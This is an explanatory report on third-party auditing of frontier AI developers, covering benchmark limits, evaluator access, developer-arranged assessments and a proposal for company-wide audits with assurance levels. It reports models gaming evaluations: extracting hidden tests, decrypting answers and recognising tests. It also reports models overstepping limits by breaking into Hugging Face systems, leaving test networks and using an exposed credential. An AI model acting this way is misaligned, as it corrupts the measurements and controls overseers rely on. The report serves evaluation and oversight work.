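# Third-party audits of AI systems beyond benchmarking: scope, access and independence

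## What a third-party audit is and why a benchmark score is not one

A third-party audit of an AI system is an independent check of a developer's safety and security claims and practices against stated criteria, and it ends with a reported conclusion. The auditor is not part of the developer or any of its customers. The company being audited is called the auditee. Most debate about these audits concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies publish a lot about the safety of their products, but outsiders can check only a small part of it.

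Much of the information outsiders get about AI systems consists of test scores. A score provides some evidence, but not enough to establish everything an audit must.

### Terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. It is one kind of evaluation, which is any test or analysis of what a system can do or tends to do. Verification means confirming that a particular claim is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the leading AI companies, gives the example of a figure for the computing power used to train a model. An audit can include both evaluation and verification. Suppose a developer states that, before release, it tested whether a model could help with cyberattacks. An auditor would evaluate the model by running cyber tests on it, and verify the developer's claim by checking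 dated logs to see that the company's own tests came before the release. The auditor would then compare the results with the company's written safety policy or the law, and report whether the company met it and how far a reader can rely on that conclusion.

The requirements an audit checks against must be set before it begins. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for the vocabulary of testing and certification, includes this in its definition, in which an auditor obtains information about an object and evaluates it objectively to determine how far the object meets those requirements.

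The standard also sorts assessments by who performs them. A first-party assessment comes from the organisation that provides the object, or that is itself the object. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the object, such as a buyer. A third-party assessment comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest. A consultant who acts for the provider and under its control is therefore doing first-party work. A contract between the two does not determine the category, because the test is control. ISO/IEC also lists regulators that protect consumers as second parties, but writers on AI tend to ignore this usage. Brundage and colleagues, for example, count pre-release testing by government institutes as third-party assessment.

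How much an auditor can find out depends partly on their access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor sends in queries and sees only the outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal data, such as its chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering) or the raw numbers it uses to choose each word. White-box access covers everything, including the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and the ability to retrain it.

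Most commercial models have guardrails, which are measures meant to stop harmful use or behaviour, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, account checks and usage monitoring. When a model refuses to explain a dangerous procedure, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or the guardrails blocked the answer. Developers therefore sometimes supply a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with all requests, to show what the model could do if its guardrails failed. Testing the guardrails themselves requires red-teaming, open-ended work in which people or programs act as attackers and adapt to what they find.

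Developers report some of this in system cards, which they publish with a model to describe its properties and risks. Brundage and colleagues found that the cards vary widely, often omit details of method, and sometimes don't name outside evaluators. A safety case goes further by presenting a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe. Either can give an auditor claims to check.

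### What a benchmark score can show

Benchmarks give auditors good evidence. They are easy to repeat, and they test every model with the same questions and marking. *Best Practice*, guidance for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a body of nine countries and the European Union), names scale and consistency as the strengths of automated tests and recommends them as a baseline or screening tool alongside periodic human review. With enough items and repeated trials, an evaluator can attach a margin of error to the result. A sudden drop in score between two versions of a model is a useful warning sign.

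Difficulties arise when a benchmark score is used in place of a judgement about safety. SWE-bench Verified illustrates two of them unusually well because its own publisher, OpenAI, examined its flaws. The benchmark consists of 500 problems, each from a real bug report in a public software project. The model receives the report and the old code, writes a repair, and passes if the repair passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 and for a time regarded it as a strong signal of progress.

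Because the projects are public, the repairs can end up in training data. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem over 15 turns. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original human repair or verbatim details of the problem. Gemini did so when given only a task's identifier. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed some of them, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for such leaks.

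Answers can also leak at test time. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, but some of its answers now appear in papers, blog posts and code sites where a model can find them. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. A model's recognition that it is probably being tested is called evaluation awareness. Leaks are not limited to coding and web search benchmarks. A published list of dangerous requests can also enter training data, and a model that has learned to refuse those requests may not refuse others like them.

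A score may also fail to measure the property it is named after. OpenAI reviewed 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its older model o3 had not solved them consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each one, and they found material faults in 59.4% of the 138. In one problem, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the problem description never mentioned that name, so correct repairs that used a different name failed. In another, the tests covered three bugs but the description mentioned only one.

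The 138 problems were the awkward ones, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole set. Still, 59.4% of 138 is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If those cannot be solved by fair means, an honest solver can score at most about 84%, and the best scores had already reached 80.9%. Further gains so close to that limit are better evidence that a model has been exposed to the hidden requirements than that it writes better software. OpenAI concluded roughly this when it stopped reporting the score in February 2026. Safety benchmarks probably have a worse version of this problem, since "safe" is much vaguer than "repairs the bug".

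A benchmark score can also depend on how the tester marks cheating. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a person needs for it. It calls this the model's time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model in several cases extracted hidden tests or expected answers instead of doing the work. METR (2026) put the horizon at about 11.3 hours if it marked the cheating as failure, its usual rule, and at more than 270 hours, over twenty times as long, if it marked the cheating as success. Discarding the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, as R&D World reported. METR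 declined to call any of these figures a robust measurement.

Sol was an extreme case, but not an isolated one. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. How often models cheat varies considerably. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, searched its records from a benchmark of 40 cybersecurity tasks for cases where models had found answers online, and identified three for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026 a group of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, to obtain a benchmark's solutions.

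That last test also shows how much the tested configuration can differ from the product. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off the production classifiers, the filters that stop ordinary users from pursuing high-risk cyber activity. One of the models was an internal prototype that the company never meant to release. This design was sensible because OpenAI wanted an upper estimate of what the models could do, and AISI's *Incident Report* describes the British institute testing with some safety filters disabled for much the same reason. But a score from such a run does not describe the public product or show how well its guardrails hold.

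Less dramatic mismatches are more common. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) complains that developers publish coding scores with very little information about the prompts, tools and surrounding software that produced them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that the same underlying model can have materially different capabilities depending on which provider serves it. Its members agree that evaluators should test whole systems as well as bare models, but its *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists how to do so as unresolved.

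Better benchmarks would fix some of this. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail: the results of any audit, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leakage, and a second score on any cleaner subset. This is a good rule for scores, but even a flawless score would describe only a model's performance on a set of tasks. It would not establish facts about the company, such as whether a thief could copy the weights, whether staff use an unreleased model that nobody monitors, or who can overrule the safety team before a launch. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating an assessment of one part as if it covered the whole.

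### Scope, access and independence

Whether an audit deserves more trust than a score depends on what the auditor examines (its scope), what the auditor may see and do (its access), and who controls the auditor (its independence). These factors mattered in the cases above. METR could read Sol's raw chain of thought, which an ordinary customer cannot. OpenAI first suspected leakage in its own models partly because GPT-5.2, in its reasoning, recalled release notes that gave away a hidden requirement. OpenAI itself decided to examine its own benchmark and publish the result, and a company with more to lose from the answer might have decided otherwise.

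In a hypothetical example, a developer correctly reports that its new assistant refused 990 of 1,000 dangerous chemistry requests on a public benchmark.

Suppose the benchmark's scope is weak because all 1,000 requests were single messages to the public app, while the company's own engineers use a version without filters, connected to software that can order laboratory supplies. The benchmark did not test that version. No one investigates the ten requests that got through, either. If they share one trick of wording, that trick is an exploit, meaning a reproducible way past the guardrails, and a person who knows it may succeed nearly every time. Finding that out requires analyzing the failures, because the refusal rate doesn't show what they have in common.

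Even when an audit's scope is broad, an auditor who sees only the system's replies cannot tell whether a separate filter produces almost all the refusals and the model itself would answer nearly everything. This matters if the weights are stolen, because the thief would get the model without the filter.

In the final case, the auditor has both, but the contract lets the developer choose which results to publish. The auditor runs two tests, the assistant does badly on one, and the public reads only about the other. In all of these cases, the published numbers are accurate.

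### From face recognition to frontier developers

Outside audits of AI began with narrower systems. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis products and found that they misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools. General-purpose models are harder to audit because they have no single task on which to measure errors and their developers keep most of the relevant facts private. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises an October 2024 workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence criticised a standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". By then government institutes in Britain and the United States had begun testing models before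 release. Brundage and colleagues judged that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators still had only black-box access and that auditing of frontier companies, as they fully define it, did not yet exist, though they counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their assurance levels. After the Hugging Face break-in, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and Redwood Research called the exercise an excellent precedent.

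Few people in the field now defend leaving developers as the only judges of their own products, but there is disagreement over how outside scrutiny should be arranged. Some rely on assessments that developers set up themselves. At the Stanford workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI described the company's external red-teaming, its work with specialist assessors such as government institutes, and the outside research it supports. Brundage and colleagues want audits of whole companies, with deep and secure access to non-public information and a stated level of assurance. Others distrust any scrutiny that depends on the developer's invitation. They press for safe harbours, which are promises or laws that protect good-faith researchers from legal action or the loss of their accounts. Brundage and colleagues also recommend safe harbours, on condition that auditors follow established good practice.

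## The case for assessments that developers arrange

Most outside testing of frontier models before release happens because the developer asked for it. The fullest defence of this practice is *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The report says that developers bring in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and that these outsiders complement internal safety teams without replacing them. It describes what the Forum's members do or have considered doing, since no standards exist yet. It does not cover broader auditing or legal compliance checks, so a model can go through several of these assessments without anyone reporting whether the company meets criteria set in advance.

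### What the outsiders are for

Frontier developers have safety frameworks, which are written policies that tie a model's dangerous abilities to the precautions it needs. These typically work in two stages. First, staff carry out a capability assessment to test whether the model crosses a threshold, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. If it does, the company adds safeguards and carries out a mitigation assessment to judge whether they work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders can take part in either stage for any of three purposes: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

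In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's own work. Assessors may rerun tests, usually those with surprising results or results close to a threshold. They may review the method, for example to decide whether a test of pathogen knowledge measures the ability to make a weapon or only a grasp of microbiology. Or they may check the whole argument from test results to release decision for bad reasoning, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a review of methods will not catch a bug in the code that ran the test, and that documents describe the safeguards engineers intended, which may not be the ones in operation.

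Robustness work uses different methods from the developer's. A conclusion deserves more confidence when teams using different methods reach it. The Forum's examples are METR and Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests whether models scheme, meaning covertly pursue aims of their own. Red-teaming the safeguards is also robustness work.

Supplementation fills gaps in the developer's staff, for instance by having an outside biosecurity specialist design a test for internal use. This can make the developer's tests much better, but because the developer controls the work, it is first-party and gives the public no independent check.

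The Forum suggests that how much of each a model needs depends partly on how close it is to a dangerous threshold. Targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far below the threshold, while one near or over it might benefit from robustness testing as well. This is a sensible way to ration effort, but it is somewhat circular, because the developer usually relies on its own tests to judge how close the model is. A company that underestimates its model will therefore also arrange too little outside scrutiny of it.

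### Why leave the choice to developers

Developers' claim to know their systems best has some basis beyond self-interest. To learn how dangerous a malicious user could make gpt-oss, its models with freely downloadable weights, OpenAI retrained them before release to bring out their worst-case abilities in areas such as biology and cyberattacks. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major labs have the infrastructure and skills for such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work. The review took several weeks and changed the final retraining procedure. OpenAI published the recommendations it adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others.

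An outsider can also underestimate a model by running it with a poor harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber exercises when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the relevant parts available. An evaluator who left that feature out would have underestimated what attackers could do with the model. OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on getting a model's strongest performance.

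However, some of the best examples in the playbook come from outsiders. Even if a company knows best how its system works, others may be better at breaking it. AISI raised the budget in its cyber exercises from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), and performance improved by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Its red-teamers also found an attack on GPT-5.5 that worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied.

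Qualified assessors are scarce. The Forum says that few people combine deep knowledge of AI with expertise in biosecurity or cybersecurity, and the same few names recur in one release after another. METR alone published four summaries of pre-release tests on Anthropic's models between June and November 2026. If a law suddenly required a thorough outside assessment of every release, either releases would be delayed or the assessments would get worse. But the present arrangement partly causes the shortage, because few people will train for work that only a handful of companies can commission. The Forum concedes that the field cannot reach the necessary scale without clear economic models.

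In the summer of 2026, the security argument became more concrete when OpenAI (2026) disclosed two incidents during outside partners' tests of its models. In the first, AISI had given its agents internet access to approximate a real attacker's conditions, and it identified 19 events in which models went beyond the simulated network. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which registered accounts with outside services and used a credential that another lab's agent had left exposed. In the second, the security company Irregular meant to run its exercises offline but misconfigured the environment, and an OpenAI model broke into a real website that it mistook for the fictional target.

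Both incidents support the Forum's condition that assessors must show they can handle privileged access before they get it. They give less support to the idea that developers should decide who gets access, because the Hugging Face break-in, which was more serious, came out of OpenAI's own testing. OpenAI's account mentions no loss of weights in either of the partners' incidents. Most outside testers have never had the kind of access needed to leak weights, which is what developers fear, and technical methods can let an auditor work with a model without being able to copy it.

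Finally, developers warn against fixing immature methods in rules, and the evidence supports them. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that the tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. By the time of Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, METR was relying mainly on information from the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model lists scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher, with METR's own tests as a complement. A law that prescribed METR's older tasks would have kept requiring them after their results had stopped being informative. But this change is also a problem for the developers' position, because as standard tests become less informative, assessors depend more on facts that only the company can supply, and the company's control over those facts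 matters more.

### The terms OpenAI published

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors with its November 2025 account. Assessors may use their work for non-commercial research and publication if they do not reveal confidential information and first submit the text to OpenAI for written approval. Confidential information includes the assessor's own work product, the terms of the agreement, and the outputs of OpenAI's unreleased models.

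OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clauses it published don't limit its review to those grounds. An assessor with an unwelcome result would have to trust OpenAI to keep to them. The definition of an unreleased model also covers individual versions and snapshots. Results from a prototype that OpenAI shelves would therefore stay confidential, and on a strict reading, so might results from a helpful-only version of a model whose ordinary version is on sale. One excerpt lifts the duty of confidence after two years for anything that is not a trade secret, but by then few readers will need to know whether the model was safe to release.

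The best argument for these terms is the access OpenAI gives assessors under them. By default, assessors get models that are public or ready for production. Where a safety question requires more, OpenAI has supplied models with fewer safeguards, helpful-only models and direct access to the chain of thought. METR, Apollo and Irregular have all published reports after OpenAI reviewed them. A company that could not check a report for trade secrets, or for details useful to an attacker, would presumably share less.

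### What the record of releases shows

By 2024, critics were complaining that developers barely used outside evaluators. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023, but it seemed to have had no special access since. Developers can reply that they have long used other outsiders and that the list of evaluators has grown. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reports that more than 100 external red-teamers worked on GPT-4o, with access to snapshots for several months before its launch. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) as outside testers. Red-teamers and evaluators are not interchangeable, because red-teamers mostly supply the developer with attacks and examples, while an evaluator such as METR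 reaches its own conclusion.

The number of evaluators is also a poor guide to how much testing they could do. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* records that AISI received an early snapshot on 22 September 2025. Anthropic released the model on 29 September, so the institute had at most a week to test it and write its summary. Apollo also tested the model, but the card doesn't say when it got access. Anthropic acknowledges that both evaluators sent their findings "on fairly short notice", and both described their work as preliminary.

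Even so, AISI found that in its scenarios the model remarked without prompting 16.6% of the time that it was in an evaluation, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo recorded no strategic deception in its tests but could not rule out that the model behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic published both results although neither was flattering, which counts in favour of testing that developers arrange. Finding out how the model would behave in tests it could not recognise would probably have taken much longer than a week.

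The 2026 releases do differ, but the comparison is rough because the evaluators and their questions also differ. For Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days of access through Anthropic's API and could see the model's reasoning. METR (2026) reports the same length of access for Claude Opus 5.5. At OpenAI, METR and Apollo have been able to use reasoning traces since GPT-5. The timing has also improved in at least one case. METR (2026) dates its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, and the model came out on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Nearly seven weeks is long enough for a finding to affect a release. Because it started so early, however, METR apparently tested an early snapshot, which may have differed from the product.

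Two weeks is still short, and METR examined only one question about these models, how far they could automate or speed up AI research. Anthropic states that it ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house. Its main reason for concluding that the model could not replace its researchers was that they had used it extensively in their daily work and seen where it fell short. This partly answers the complaint, because an outside evaluator with ten days of access could not gather that kind of evidence.

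The same card also shows how a company can make an outside assessment sound broader than it was. In the summary, Anthropic rates the risk from automated AI research as low and adds that METR's findings were consistent with this. METR states in a later footnote that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". Both statements are accurate, but a reader who stopped at the summary could easily think that METR had confirmed Anthropic's judgement under its safety policy, when it had done what the Forum calls robustness work.

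Developers who choose their assessors can also exclude one. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit the model to AISI before release, the first time it had excluded the institute, while giving access to similar American organisations. Just a week earlier, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release. Anthropic had given no reason when ITPro published, but British officials reportedly feared that American companies were becoming protectionist, and the United States had restricted foreign access to earlier Mythos models in June. The contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show that the Mythos 5.2 system card in November again included AISI's results.

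## The case for deep-access audits of whole companies

Under the arrangements described so far, the developer decides which model outsiders test, for how long, and what question the test should answer. Brundage and colleagues want something closer to a financial audit. Private auditors, commercial or non-profit, would get secure access to non-public information, judge the whole company, and publish a conclusion that others could use without seeing the evidence. Public authorities would set the rules for these auditors and penalise negligent ones.

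Requiring companies to publish more is a poor substitute for audits, because much of what an outsider would need to know, such as how a company protects its weights or which attacks still get past its filters, would also help thieves and attackers. Interpreting this information takes an expert, too. Companies in other industries already show confidential material to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their networks, and Brundage and colleagues think AI companies could do the same for safety.

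Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote the idea, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a kind of think tank that plans some pilot audits but does not aim to become the main auditor. Some of the proposal's authors have a stake in the outcome. Two work at the AI Underwriting Company, which The Decoder lists among AVERI's funders, and others work at METR and Apollo, which would presumably get some of the auditing work. Not every author endorses every claim in the proposal.

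### What the auditors would examine

The proposal applies to developers that keep their weights private and whose systems are no more than a year behind the best. It names four categories of risk:

- Intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, fraud or weapons development with a model's help.
- Unintended system behaviour, where a system does serious harm that neither its developer nor its user wanted, for instance by permanently deleting critical files.
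- Information security, which includes the theft of weights or customer data and sabotage of the models.
- Emergent social phenomena, meaning harms that grow out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement to self-harm.

Brundage and colleagues tested the list against the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms. Its categories covered all of them except incidents with narrow systems, such as Waymo's self-driving cars, and incidents that did little damage. This is a fairly weak test, because the database contains only harms that have already happened and that someone noticed. The list deliberately omits slow changes to society, such as the loss of skills or the transformation of the economy, to focus on harms that an auditor can link directly to a company's conduct.

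According to the paper, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both aimed at frontier developers, omit the fourth category and cover only part of the first two. An auditor who checked only compliance with these laws would not have to ask whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. For each category, the auditor would therefore verify the company's claims and evaluate its conduct against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. Comparison with best practice matters most when a company has promised very little, because checking its claims would then reveal almost nothing.

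Auditors would examine three areas for each risk: models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. To assess the risk of weight theft, for example, they would first check who can open the files. For hardware, they would check the security of the data centres and what the chips are running, because a large block of unexplained computing time may mean poor records or an undisclosed model. For governance, they would check who would respond to an alarm and whether staff feel able to raise one. Examining governance also helps auditors judge the other evidence, since a reassuring test report deserves less trust if its writer was under pressure to meet a launch date.

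### Four ways to be right about a part and wrong about the company

The main argument for examining so much is the risk of abstraction errors, of which Brundage and colleagues describe four forms.

Portfolio blindness comes from auditing only the most visible or best-behaved system. A developer runs many systems, including research prototypes, partner previews, versions tuned for a single customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Even a thorough audit of ChatGPT would have missed the risk that led to the Hugging Face break-in, which came out of OpenAI's internal testing.

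Configuration drift occurs when the software around a model changes after the audit, or already differs from what the auditor tested. A new tool, a looser filter or a different system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) can make the same weights much more dangerous. For example, an auditor who tested GPT-5.5 without the harness feature that helps it through long cyber exercises might have concluded that it could not sustain a long attack. OpenAI could then have made that conclusion wrong by adding the feature to a product, without changing the weights.

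A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. An attacker can divide a harmful project into requests that each look innocent and spread them over several accounts. The model answers each request properly, and no single account breaks a rule. Academics demonstrated this first, and companies have since found it in real use. Testing the model or its filters would not reveal it, because someone has to compare activity across accounts. An auditor who tests only the model can also overestimate the risk, because strong controls can keep it low even when the model looks alarming.

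The last form is a boundary mismatch, in which a company secures its product well but its internal systems poorly. It may check every customer's identity, limit requests and watch for abuse, while giving its stored weights and research files much weaker protection. Those checks would not hinder a thief who had taken the weights. Brundage and colleagues point out that at least two frontier companies have had AI research secrets stolen.

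These examples establish that a clean result for one component is little evidence about the company as a whole, but not that a company-wide audit would find the dangerous component. An auditor with a fixed budget who examines everything will examine each part less closely. The proposal partly allows for this by letting individual audits stay narrow if they relate their conclusions to the wider company and other audits cover the rest. METR's experience also gives the argument some support. After trying periodic assessment of a company, METR judged it much more promising than assessing a single model at release for misalignment risks, which come from AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend (*June 2026 progress report*, 2026).

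### The four assurance levels

Since no auditor can examine everything, readers need to know how much doubt remains. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this. A level describes how much confidence the audit's conclusion deserves, not how good the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. A separate scale, AL1 to AL3, grades only what an evaluator may see and do.

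The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The costs in the table are loose estimates, and the readiness dates are from January 2026.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Several versions of one system through an API; reasoning traces; filters on or off; company statements | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; safety cases; incident records; staff interviews | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed computing records; any process or decision | Full access to the organisation; tamper-evident logs; short-notice inspections |
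| Methods | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited red-teaming; document review | Repeating a sample of company tests; extensive red-teaming; checking that the audited model is the deployed one | Automated monitoring of models and computing use; review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware checks; several independent teams; attempts to defeat the monitoring itself |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
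| Cannot detect | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as collusion or compromised monitoring | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
| Example conclusion | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably assist novel cyberattacks | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Computing records show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Hardware and cryptographic records confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on dangerous retraining |
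| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness | Achievable now | Early to mid-2026 | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 with prompt investment | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 with prompt investment |

The lower levels can catch errors but not a company determined to deceive the auditor. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that the sample is representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. The auditor can still find honest mistakes because nobody has removed the evidence. If staff skipped a test required by the release policy, the log will lack an entry and the auditor can notice the gap. A deceptive company could forge the entry or leave the model off the list of systems it discloses.

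Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem, because the auditor must be confident that nothing important is missing. At AAL-3, accounting for computing power helps, because training a large model occupies many chips for a long time. If an auditor could match 97% of a company's computing time to known work, any secret training must have fitted into the remaining 3%, though at the largest companies 3% is still a lot. This method does not help detect acts that need hardly any computing power, such as carrying weights out of a data centre on a USB stick or switching off a safety feature. For these, the proposal relies partly on people, and AAL-4 includes bounties for whistleblowers who report theft or unaccounted computing power.

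The dates for the upper levels look optimistic, even with the condition about investment. In January, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Some of the technology has advanced since. They mention PySyft, software that lets an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions, and note that it had been tried only on small systems outside production. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced such a test on a proprietary Gemini model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* names the evaluators as AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute. This is useful progress, but running secret questions on one of Google's lighter models is much easier than tracking every training run in a company.

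AAL-2 should have been ready by mid-2026, but no auditor appears to have claimed to reach it that year. One candidate is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered more than public products, but its assessment window was only four weeks, and AAL-2 calls for months of work.

Later arrangements may come closer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four outside groups, although NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described it as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Brundage and colleagues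 list embedded auditors among the practical routes to continuous monitoring, so these programmes may in some respects go beyond AAL-2. However, neither company seems to have assigned its programme an AAL, and access alone does not determine the level, so readers still have to judge for themselves how much confidence the results deserve.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the scope of AAL-2 and above as the most expansive in the literature, but adds that nobody has proposed auditing what a company's own people understand. This gap could become serious as AI does more of the research, because a company might have complete records and approved procedures even though none of its employees could explain why a safeguard works.

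### Conclusions that expire

An accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within a week. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way users reach the system. If one of these changed materially, the conclusion would lapse or drop to a lower level until an auditor had reviewed it. For example, a company that gave an audited chatbot the ability to run code could no longer advertise the old result as current.

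How often something is checked would depend on how quickly it changes. Auditors might examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year. Each training run, release or serious incident would prompt a separate review, and automated tools would continuously monitor the behaviour of public systems. Similarly, an aviation organisation must seek an amendment to its certificate if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

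Applying this to AI is harder, because developers update their systems far more often and there is no agreed definition of a material change. Auditors would never finish if every filter adjustment counted, but they would miss configuration drift if only new models did. They also need to know when a system has changed. Brundage and colleagues suggest that statistical fingerprints in a model's outputs may reveal altered weights, but there is little research on whether outsiders can reliably detect a new system prompt or filter.

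Frequent model releases strengthen the case for auditing whole companies. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 less than ten weeks after Mythos 5.1. A months-long audit of Mythos 5.1 alone could easily have finished after its successor was out. Findings about how Anthropic decides to release a model would probably stay useful for longer.

### Why not leave it to governments?

Government institutes already test models, but Brundage and colleagues don't want them to do most of the auditing. They argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, adapt too slowly, and cannot match private salaries. They also worry about concentrating power, because an agency that wrote the rules and conducted every audit could more easily investigate a company for political reasons. Private auditors might also act as neutral intermediaries between rival countries where neither government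 would admit the other's inspectors.

The argument about expertise is weaker for Britain than for most countries. By the paper's figures, AISI has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR and Apollo together have at most about 70 employees. The argument about power is more persuasive, and it would still apply if every government could hire as well as Britain.

Brundage and colleagues don't trust a purely private system either. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The American aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, but in internal surveys 39% reported "undue pressure" from management. Brundage and colleagues use the case to show why auditors must come from outside the company. The case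 also illustrates a risk in their own proposal, because a public authority that leaves the technical work to others can lose the ability to judge whether it was done well.

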